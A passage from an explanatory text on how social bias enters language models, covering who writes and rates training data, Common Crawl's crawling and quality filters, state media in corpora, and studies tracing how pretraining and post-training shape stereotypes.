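Developers usually control only the filter. If it kept A's and B's pages at the same rate, B's share would rise to one page in six. To raise B's share to half by filtering alone, developers would have to keep B's pages at five times the rate of A's.

The multiplication is exact only if each rate is measured on the people who got through the previous steps. If the members of B who are online are mostly its wealthier and better-educated members, a filter may keep a larger fraction of their writing than of other members' writing. Using a rate measured on the whole group would then make the product too low. The 12% would also come mostly from these wealthier and better-educated members, which the share alone does not show.

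Sampling error is the chance difference between a sample and its source. It shrinks as the sample grows, while sampling bias persists. In a random draw of 1,000 pages from this corpus, B's share will typically be within about one percentage point of 12%. In a draw of a million pages, it will typically be within 0.03 points of 12%, but the larger sample does not move it toward 50%. More data reduce sampling bias only if they are collected in a different way, for instance if someone digitises B's newspapers.

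### Who writes

Counts of web text do not distinguish people who lack internet access from people who choose not to post, because neither group leaves any text. Wikipedia separates choice from access better than most sites, because almost anyone who can read it can also edit it. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that volunteers contribute most of its content and that developers use it to train language models. According to Wikimedia Norge's *Gender gap*, less than 15% of Wikipedia editors worldwide are women. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, puts the share at roughly 10% to 15%.

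Women are also a small share of the people Wikipedia describes. WikiProject Women in Red, a group of editors who write missing biographies of women, counted 2,135,812 biographies on English Wikipedia in June 2026, of which 20.38% were about women. The share had passed 20% in December 2024, so it rose by less than 0.4 percentage points in 18 months.

Measured against equal shares, that is a bias of almost −30 points. The biographies cover all of history, and most past societies kept women out of the positions that make people notable, so the gap does not show that today's editors pass over women who deserve an article. A narrower comparison gives the opposite result. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026) describes a census of 5,825 biology professors at American research universities, in which 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had a Wikipedia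 biography. Women were 36% of the professors and about 41% of those with a biography. But the census covers only one profession in one country, so it is weak evidence about the other two million articles.

Wikipedia has other slants besides gender. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews research showing that Wikipedia's editors are less likely to come from rural areas and that a small number of them write most of the text. Seven of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often are American presidents, two are major figures in Christianity, and the other is Queen Victoria.

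Users of Reddit, a large discussion site, have influenced training data through their votes as well as their posts. To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts that had at least three upvotes, so Reddit's users selected text that other people had written. In 2016, during the period when users were choosing these pages, 71% of Reddit's users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% were liberal compared with 19% conservative. These figures cover users in general rather than voters. In a public replica of the collection, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* supplying the most.

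### What Common Crawl collects and misses

Most developers start from Common Crawl rather than crawling the web themselves. Common Crawl is a small Californian nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives its archive away. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, reports that more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens came from this archive. Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70% to 90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. This estimate is hard to check because the leading companies no longer disclose their data and several run their own crawlers.

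Common Crawl decides what to visit mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how well other websites link to a domain:

centrality of a domain = sum, over all other domains, of 1 ÷ (number of links on the shortest path to it)

The crawler scores a site by the domains that link to it. Each domain that links directly adds 1, each domain two links away adds ½, and so on. A newspaper's site with direct links from 1,000 domains and another 20,000 domains two links away scores 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 from these domains. A village association with two direct links and 30 domains two links away scores 2 + 15 = 17. Domains with higher scores are more likely to enter the crawl, and the crawler copies more of their pages. The score does not depend on a page's language or quality. But links come from people who already run websites, so a community with few websites of its own tends to score low, however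 much its members write.

Common Crawl stops each monthly crawl at about three billion pages. Its list of known addresses had 25 billion entries in August 2023, and even that list did not cover the whole web. Common Crawl gives higher priority to pages it has not visited recently, but its engineer told Baack that about half the addresses in a monthly crawl had appeared in earlier ones. Combining several crawls therefore yields less new text than their combined page count suggests. A crawl ten times as large would reach lower-ranked sites, but the director expects it would also bring in more junk and lower the overall quality.

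Common Crawl's engineer says it is "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web. The crawler also rarely copies PDFs, and it takes only some of the pages on each site. Facebook has long blocked it, and a growing number of publishers, including the *New York Times*, now block it to keep their work out of AI training. Some blocking is unintentional. Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, warns that default settings in the services that deliver and protect websites now "silently block" such crawlers.

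Skrenta (2026), the organisation's executive director, says in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". This is a sensible aim for a web archive, but representing the open web is different from representing the world's people. A crawl could represent the open web perfectly and still contain almost nothing from people who write only in private messages.

Common Crawl appears to contain a larger share of English than the web it samples. English accounts for roughly 41% of the latest crawl, according to Burns. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), by OBDILCI, a group that studies languages on the internet, found only 22% for the million most visited websites. The two counts used different samples, and their methods also differ because OBDILCI's program allows for sites that offer the same content in several languages. One reason Common Crawl would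 lean further towards English, according to Baack, is that its computers are in the United States, so multilingual sites tend to show them the English version.

Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis of Common Crawl's page counts for August 2026, puts Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages, though about 65 million people speak it as their first language. English has about six times as many native speakers but more than 3,000 times as many pages. Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers, gets 0.0046%. These figures depend on software that guesses each page's language, and *CommonLID* (2026) reports that such software still performs poorly on web text in many languages. Developers use the same kind of software to decide which pages go into a corpus, so its mistakes can also remove text from languages that already have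 little.

Geography is harder to measure because 45% of pages in Common Crawl's 2026 statistics have .com or .net addresses, which can belong to anyone. North American domain endings account for only 1.59% of pages because American sites rarely use them. African endings such as .ng and .ke account for 0.61%, up from 0.03% in 2009, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) examined FineWeb, a large public training corpus made from Common Crawl, and found that the amount of text about cultural topics differed between world regions by a factor of more than a hundred.

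### What quality filters keep

Raw web pages include a lot of spam, menus and repeated boilerplate, so developers filter them. One way is to choose some text they consider good and train a small classifier to find pages that resemble it. GPT-3's developers chose Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had upvoted. These sources are also in the corpus, so Wikipedia's editors, for example, contribute their own words and set the style that other pages are judged against.

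Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Topic and style partly explain these differences. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised it by 9. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary prizes.

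The sample includes only schools that used one company's website template, so it does not represent all student journalism. The study also did not vary a school's wealth while holding its articles constant. However, the filter was not given schools' locations and detected differences between neighbourhoods from the words alone, so removing information about authors would not make such a filter neutral.

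*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to infer the creator's interests, occupation and country. One filter was a set of rules on features such as length, repetition and symbols, devised by the developers of a model called Gopher. The table shows the share of pages these rules removed for some of the least and most affected groups. The last column divides the share kept for the more affected group by the share kept for the less affected one, giving a relative rate like the 0.7 in the invented example.

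| Least and most affected | Removed | Relative rate of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Law sites, women's fashion sites | 19%, 47% | 0.65 |
| Counsellors, jewellery designers | 16%, 42% | 0.69 |
| Northern Europe, Eastern Asia | 26%, 31% | 0.93 |

A rate of 0.7 is therefore realistic for occupations at the two extremes but far too low for regions, at least under these rules. Among the pages that filters often marked down, the researchers found many product lists and pages that had probably been mostly pictures originally. Few developers will regret losing a price list, but a jeweller's own writing may be hard to find elsewhere.

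Filters that check for English affect geographic representation more directly. Lucy and colleagues found that these filters can remove English text from countries where English is not the main language, partly because they assign each page a single language. *AboutMe* had already discarded pages that a language detector rated as unlikely to be English, so it probably understates this loss. Within English, *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language was better represented in a widely used corpus before filtering than after.

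Newer filters use other standards of good writing. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small open model, describes FineWeb-Edu, which contains 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier judged "educational". The classifier was trained on ratings by another language model, Llama 3. The DCLM corpus has more conversational text. The developers of SmolLM2 used a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM because it did well on a set of standard tests. Their choice of text therefore depended on both Llama 3's ratings and the test results. Although neither refers to any social group, people who write like a textbook are not a random sample of writers.

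### State media in web corpora

Governments can afford to publish in bulk, in many languages and without charging readers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for state media, which they define as news sites that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. This includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among the state media pages in English, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

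State media also fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages in the corpus. Multiplying the figures suggests less propaganda than the earlier figure does alone.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government-controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent public broadcasters | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The controlled outlets hardly gained, while the independent ones almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers opting out of crawling, which independent outlets did far more often. The exact figures depend on which outlets count as controlled, since the researchers applied the 2025 classifications to every year. With the 2022 classifications, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

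State media supply a much larger share of pages in smaller languages. They account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, more than half of them from controlled outlets, and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. The shares for Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%) and Māori (6.8%) are similar to the Belarusian share, but those pages come from independent broadcasters. State media account for only 0.2% of Chinese pages because there is so much other Chinese text.

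Counting by website misses text that other sites copy. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for shared wording instead. They compared 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, another public training corpus, with newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and articles from a state-backed news app. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. These made up about 0.2% of the Chinese documents, the same as Li and colleagues' share for Chinese, although the two studies used different corpora and definitions.

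To test whether such text can change a model, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All three then had the same English post-training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other texts had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on the most scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

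The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative part because it suggests that the government's own wording has an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese reporting. It is weaker evidence of the size of the effect in a commercial model, whose training data mixes such articles with vast amounts of other text.

For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. Given the first half of a distinctive 20-word phrase from the state articles, several models completed it between 3% and almost 10% of the time, so the phrase was probably in their training data. The researchers also put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants read both answers in the same language, without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose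 the answer to the Chinese question about half the time. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, less press freedom tended to go with more favourable answers about the government in that language, relative to English. This last result is a correlation, and less critical writing by ordinary citizens could also produce it.

The difference between languages persists in newer systems. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images, and found framing that matched the Chinese state's position in 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of answers to English ones. Every model had a higher rate in Chinese, by a similar factor whether or not it came from China. Instructions from Chinese regulators are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the result does not distinguish the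 influence of state media from that of other Chinese text.

### Who writes and rates the fine-tuning data

Web corpora contain text from millions of people, while a fine-tuning dataset may depend on a few dozen. With so few contributors, sampling error also matters, because one or two unusual people can shift the whole dataset. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, for which OpenAI used 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed them and received 19 replies. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, most came from the United States or Southeast Asia, and there were roughly as many women as men. OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers in a screening test.

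The team also asked new contractors, who had produced none of the training data, to compare the models. They preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original group did, which is good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 individuals. However, the new contractors came from the same hiring firms, so this comparison would not have revealed any slant common to the people those firms recruit.

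Recruiting volunteers can bring in far more contributors without making them more representative. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages in 35 languages that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated for an open chatbot. In a survey of contributors, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The project had over 300 times as many contributors as InstructGPT but a much less even balance of men and women. Contributors chose whether to answer the survey, so the true shares may be somewhat different.

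Later projects chose their raters deliberately. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that matched the census. Participants talked to 21 language models and rated the answers, and the researchers linked each rating to the person's background and stated values. People from different regions raised different topics and ranked the models differently, so a developer who recruited raters in only one region could choose a different model than one who recruited more widely.

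Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and fine-tuned models on the ratings of particular groups. Men rated the same kinds of answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models tuned on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Demographic differences don't always affect ratings. Black and white raters made similar judgements in the study of offensive posts, so a developer has to find out which differences matter for a given question.

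Even a varied panel of raters cannot express the full range of its preferences if all the answers on offer reflect similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. The researchers deliberately generated more varied answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons. The French government's compar:IA widens participation by opening the voting to the public, but its voters still select themselves.

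### When a corpus need not represent the population

Developers can reply that a useful model doesn't need training text that represents the population proportionally. For many uses, this is right. The boiling point of ethanol does not depend on who writes about it, and a corpus in which chemists write most of the chemistry is better than one in which everybody contributes equally. The same is true of computer code. Proportional representation can also leave a language with too little text. A language with 0.1% of the world's speakers would get 0.1% of the text, and a developer who wants the model to work well in that language may need to collect more.

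Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because choosing texts to suit one goal can conflict with another. A chatbot for the general public serves many goals at once. Some users will ask it what people in a certain country think, or have it play a typical voter. The answer then depends directly on the make-up of the corpus, since the model can only report the views of people whose words it was trained on. Users who write in a dialect that filters tend to remove need the model to understand them, even if they ask about chemistry.

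Sampling bias can also affect factual uses of a model, even when every source is accurate. If Wikipedia omits a scientist, a model trained on it may have no information about that scientist. When independent broadcasters withdraw from a crawl, the remaining reports on a border dispute may leave out one side's case.

The reply is weakest for preference training. Many of the questions raters judge, such as how blunt an answer should be or when a joke is offensive, have no correct answer apart from what some group of people prefers. Developers use the ratings as a proxy for what the model's users want, so the method depends partly on whether the raters resemble those users.

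## How a model learns bias from its pretraining text

Pretraining adjusts a model's predictions until they resemble what people wrote, and that is enough to teach the model their stereotypes. Suppose that 100 sentences in a corpus begin "The nurse said that" and continue with a pronoun, which is "she" in 80 of them and "he" in 20. At each position, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the model gives "she" the probability *p* and "he" the remainder, the average penalty in bits is

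penalty = −0.8 log₂ *p* − 0.2 log₂(1 − *p*)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.72 bits, when *p* is 0.8, the same as the share in the corpus. A model that gave the two pronouns equal chances would have a penalty of 1 bit, and one that gave "she" 95% would have a penalty of 0.92. Training therefore pushes the model away from both an even split and exaggeration. The model learns a stereotype in the same way that it learns grammar and facts, such as that "The capital of France is" usually comes before "Paris", because each helps it predict the next word.

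Few sentences occur 100 times, so a model also has to generalise from similar ones. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) analyses this mathematically for transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. After the first training steps, the network's weights approximately reflect how often one token follows another token or tokens similar to it. A pattern in sentences about nurses could therefore affect predictions about midwives, even if the corpus rarely mentions midwives.

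### Pointwise mutual information

Raw co-occurrence counts mix up association with frequency. "He" may often appear near "nurse" just because "he" is a common word. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [P(*u*, *v*) ÷ (P(*u*) × P(*v*))]

In a hypothetical corpus of one million passages, 2,000 contain "nurse". "She" appears in a fifth of all passages, so it would be expected to appear by chance in 400 of those 2,000. It appears in 800, twice as many, so the pointwise mutual information of the two words is log₂ 2 = 1.

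| | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with the pronoun | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Passages with "nurse" and the pronoun | 800 | 300 |
| Number expected by chance | 400 | 600 |
| PMI with "nurse" | 1 | −1 |

The two PMI values differ by 2, so "nurse" is 2² = 4 times as strongly associated with "she" as with "he". The raw counts differ by a factor of only 2.7 because "he" is more common than "she" in this corpus.

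PMI measures association well, but pretraining rewards something slightly different. To predict the pronoun in these passages, a model should match the raw counts, 800 to 300, which also reflect how common "he" is overall. Researchers who compare PMI with a model's preferences therefore need to account for word frequency separately.

### When the bias appears

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured bias in over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers have published both the checkpoints and the training text. The researchers scored each checkpoint on StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs by how often it preferred the stereotyped sentence, after adjusting for length.

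The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters that was pretrained on some four trillion tokens.

| Checkpoint | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% |
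| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

Yahia and colleagues define the acquisition of bias as the period when the bias score rises most sharply, and place it in the first 6.82% of pretraining. Almost two-thirds of the overall rise came in the first 0.5% of pretraining, or about 21 billion tokens. After the 6.82% mark, the overall score rose by less than two points. With 1,677 pairs, the margin of error is more than two points, so the later changes are too small to interpret.

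The change from the untrained model's score is a better guide to what the model learned than the distance from 50%, the usual reference standard. The untrained model, in the first row, has random parameters and cannot have learned any stereotypes, yet it chose the stereotyped sentence about religion only 21% of the time. It gives every token roughly the same probability, so after the length adjustment it favours whichever sentence has fewer tokens for its length. Training raised the figure to 44%, a large move towards religious stereotypes, but by the benchmark's standard the finished model still leans slightly against them.

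Bias rose with scores on LAMBADA, a test of general language ability in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Depending on the stretch of pretraining, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 on StereoSet and between 0.89 and 0.96 on CrowS-Pairs. A model may learn bias and language ability from the same patterns, but the correlation is weak evidence for this, because any two measures that rise quickly at first and slowly later will correlate.

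The study could not use BBQ, the question-answering test, to find when in training the bias appeared. Early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, and the two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters, even after post-training. A model that nearly always answers "A" gets a bias score close to zero because the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters.

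### What the match with the corpus establishes

If models learn stereotypes from co-occurrence, they should favour a stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words are more strongly associated in the corpus. Yahia and colleagues tested this with sentence pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". They counted how often each adjective appeared within 40 words of "Italy" in a sample of the model's own pretraining text. They then subtracted the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy", so a positive difference means "Italy" is more strongly associated with "lazy".

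At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the pairs by this difference and by the model's preference, removed the part of each ranking that word frequency and sentence length could predict, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The untrained models showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both benchmarks. In OLMo 2 it rose sharply, then remained fairly stable through the rest of training, including post-training. Most types of bias showed the correlation when tested separately.

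This is good evidence that a model's preferences resemble its corpus pair by pair, beyond a general leaning towards stereotypes. The correlation is absent at the start, which also shows that it does not come from the way the test sentences are built. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar match for whole texts. The proportions of women and men in each occupation in the Dolma corpus correlate with those in texts by OLMo 7B, a model trained on Dolma.

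Neither result establishes that the co-occurrences caused the preferences. A corpus in which "Italy" often appears near "lazy" probably also contains jokes and anecdotes that convey the stereotype without using either word. The model could have learned the stereotype from those, and the correlation would look the same. To test whether the co-occurrences are the cause, researchers have to change the text, retrain the model and compare the results.

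*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers repeated the last 7% of pretraining from a saved checkpoint, using the same text but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in gender bias had to come from the pronouns or from chance variation between runs.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change near the start of pretraining. They selected professions for which OLMo 2 showed a bias, found the documents that mentioned them, and changed the pronouns to the gender that went against the stereotype. They then retrained the model on the altered text and tested it on WinoBias, where a model has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like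 the design." They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. The gap shrank in both the 1B and the 7B model, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. For the 1B model, they altered the text used in steps 5,500 to 6,000, within the period when Yahia and colleagues saw bias rising fastest.

Pronouns near a profession affect the bias a model learns, but Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments on facts suggest that co-occurrence explains only part of such learning. When they replaced every document in a stretch of training text that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", models learned fewer of the facts. Their accuracy still was 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would give. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either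 half, which was between 17% and 44% of the text. The learning that remained without co-occurrence may have come from earlier training text or from connections across several documents. If stereotypes behave similarly, deleting every passage that pairs a group with an insult would weaken the association without eliminating it.

These experiments changed only short stretches of early training, 500 steps for the 1B model and 150 for the 7B model, so they do not show how much of the effect would last until the end of training. The bias experiments also swapped only pronouns, which are unusually easy to change. No equally simple edit exists for the many ways a text can associate a nationality with laziness.

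### Different runs and different corpora

Two models trained on the same text can still differ, because a random seed sets their initial parameters and the order of the training data. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, each trained with a different seed. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores differed by at most 3.94 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.83% to 65.28%.

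The second range, 19.44 points, is a difference of only 14 pairs, because CrowS-Pairs has just 72 pairs about physical appearance. If the result for each pair were a coin toss weighted to the average score of 57%, the highest and lowest of ten runs would typically differ by about 18 points. The range is therefore better evidence that scores from small categories are unreliable than that some seeds produce models with much stronger prejudices about looks. Developers would also gain little by choosing the seed with the best score, because the seed closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the ranking of the seeds kept changing during training.

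The study also compared 25 pretraining recipes, using existing models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their training text. Models from all 25 recipes favoured stereotypes on both benchmarks, scoring 52.0% to 59.7% on CrowS-Pairs and 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. The table shows how many percentage points some changes to a corpus moved the overall scores. DCLM is the conversational web corpus that SmolLM2 also used, and both classifiers are quality filters.

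| Change to the corpus | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma without Reddit | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Dolma without FLAN, a collection of instructions | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Falcon and Common Crawl text, best 10% by DCLM's classifier | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| DCLM, best 10% by DCLM's classifier | −1.8 | +1.0 |
| DCLM, best 3% by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | −7.2 | −1.9 |

Removing Reddit hardly changed the total scores. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but the benchmarks' race scores moved in opposite directions. Mixing corpora also had irregular effects. On StereoSet, a mixture of 75% DCLM and 25% Dolma scored higher than either corpus alone.

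The comparison used only one seed for each recipe, and changing the seed alone moved the smaller Pythia models' scores by up to four points. Most of the differences in the table could therefore be due to chance. The clear exception is the strictest filter for educational text, which lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by seven points, but its effect on StereoSet was small enough to be due to chance too. These results give little support to common intuitions about which sources are harmful, such as the idea that a model trained without Reddit would be much less prejudiced.

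*Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (Ali, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the effect of a corpus on bias depends on the size of the model. The researchers pretrained BERT in four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on either Common Crawl or Wikipedia. With Common Crawl, larger models completed sentences about social groups more negatively. With Wikipedia, larger models had stronger gender stereotypes about occupations. Both patterns matched slants in the training text. The Common Crawl text was more negative about the groups, and Wikipedia articles on occupations contained more male pronouns.

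This would make sense if larger models fit their training text, including its particular biases, more closely. Yet when Ali and colleagues fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments, the larger ones generally had smaller gaps between groups in how often they wrongly flagged harmless comments. Larger models may learn the task itself better and so rely less on crude cues such as the word "Muslim".

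All four models were tiny by current standards, and newer results on the effect of size depend on the test. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), explicit stereotyping fell almost to zero (0.03) in a model with 405 billion parameters, while implicit stereotyping rose with size and reached 0.72. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports 15 correlations between model size and bias in each of two test formats. Nine were significant in one format, all showing more bias in larger models, but only one was significant in the other. Released models also differ in training text and post-training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models. It is unsafe to assume that a larger model will be either more or less biased.

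### Where stereotypes sit inside a model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. Activation patching tests which activations matter by copying them from one run of the model to another, as a mechanic might swap parts one at a time between a working car and a faulty one.

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) gives a simple example. After "The nurse said that", the 2019 model GPT-2 tends to continue with "she". Researchers run the model on "The man said that" and save its activations. They then run it on the nurse sentence, replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the prediction shifts towards "he", that component affects the choice of pronoun.

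Yahia and colleagues used a variant with three runs. The first measures how much the model prefers stereotyped sentences. In the second, they add random noise to the word for the group, which weakens the preference. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one original activation, to see how much of the lost preference returns:

share recovered = (restored − noisy) ÷ (original − noisy)

For gender in OLMo 2 1B, the average preference was 0.241, measured as a difference in log probability per token. Noise reduced it to 0.145. Restoring the activation for the group word at the first layer raised it to about 0.212, recovering 70% of what the noise had removed. A large recovery is unsurprising because that activation is close to where the noise was added.

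Scrambling the group word with noise removed only 40% of the preference for the stereotyped adjectives. Some traces of the word may have survived, but those adjectives may also be more likely in any sentence, whoever it is about. A sentence-pair score can therefore count a preference for common words as a social bias.

The components that mattered also differed between models. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Restoring several neighbouring attention layers at the group word recovered 78% of the lost gender preference in Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 1% in Llama 3.2 1B. Knowing where stereotypes are in one model may therefore be of little use for another.

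Other researchers have looked for the individual parts of a model that contain a stereotype. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, trained a classifier to tell stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones using the activations of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. A small set of neurons, the individual numbers within an activation, supplied most of the information the classifier used, but switching them off hardly changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. Yang and colleagues, in an earlier study that D'Souza reviews, did reduce measured bias by masking a few attention heads (subdivisions of an attention layer). The two results are compatible because researchers may be able to read a stereotype from a part of the model that it doesn't use when it writes.

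Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, found a similar separation in three models with eight or nine billion parameters. They used questions like the BBQ one about a grandfather and grandson booking a taxi, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. Classifiers were best at distinguishing the correct answer from the stereotyped one when they used activations from the middle layers, but activations influenced the model's answer most at the last layer. The two peaks were 36% to 53% of the model's depth apart.

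Both peaks are hard to interpret. The passages in the classifier test contradicted the stereotype, so a classifier could succeed by picking out answers that conflicted with the passage, without detecting the stereotype itself. The last layer feeds directly into the output, so it is likely to have the most influence on any answer, stereotyped or not.

The researchers also compared languages. They switched off individual features, which are recurring patterns of activation that a separate program had identified, and measured the effect on a different set of stereotypes in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6% to 18% of the features had similar effects across languages, and none had similar effects across all types of stereotype. Switching off a feature may therefore reduce an age stereotype in English without affecting the same stereotype in Dutch, or one about disability. This fits the finding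 in *StereoTales* (2026) that the language of a prompt affects which harmful stereotypes a model produces.

### What post-training leaves in place

Researchers can also use patching to compare a model before and after post-training, because both versions have the same structure. Yahia and colleagues moved activations from the base version into the post-trained one, and vice versa, for OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. For the group word at the first layer, the transplanted activations recovered about as much of the preference as the model's own. The shares differed by at most 0.024, and no difference was statistically significant.

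Post-training did not significantly reduce the size of the preference either. Across three models and three types of bias (gender, race and profession), only three of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant change, and all three were increases. The largest was 14.1%, for professions in OLMo 2. The researchers conclude that reducing bias effectively requires making changes during pretraining rather than relying on post-training.

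The evidence supports the narrower claim that post-training left the learned associations largely intact in three small models. Post-training had changed their parameters very little, so it is unsurprising that their activations remained interchangeable. The study's checkpoints go up to 13 billion parameters, but the patched models have only about 1 to 1.5 billion, far fewer than leading chatbots.

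The use of sentence-pair tests is the more serious limitation, because they measure the probabilities of pre-written sentences, while post-training mainly changes how a model answers requests. A model could learn to avoid a stereotype in its answers and still assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak report that each stage of post-training raised the odds of a female character in stories OLMo 3 7B wrote about workers of unstated gender, but the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

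## Bias that the model adds to what its data contain

Language models copy stereotypes from their training text, but they can also add bias of their own, so finding better text may not remove all of it. Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) observe in *From n-gram to Attention* that most studies attribute bias mainly to web data and give much less attention to the design of the model.

### The argument that bias is only a data problem

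The argument has three premises:

1. Training makes the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data.
2. Nothing else favours one model over another that fits the data equally well.
3. The model's outputs follow the probabilities it has learned.

Together they imply that a corpus in which 70% of engineers are men will produce a model that makes 70% of its engineers men.

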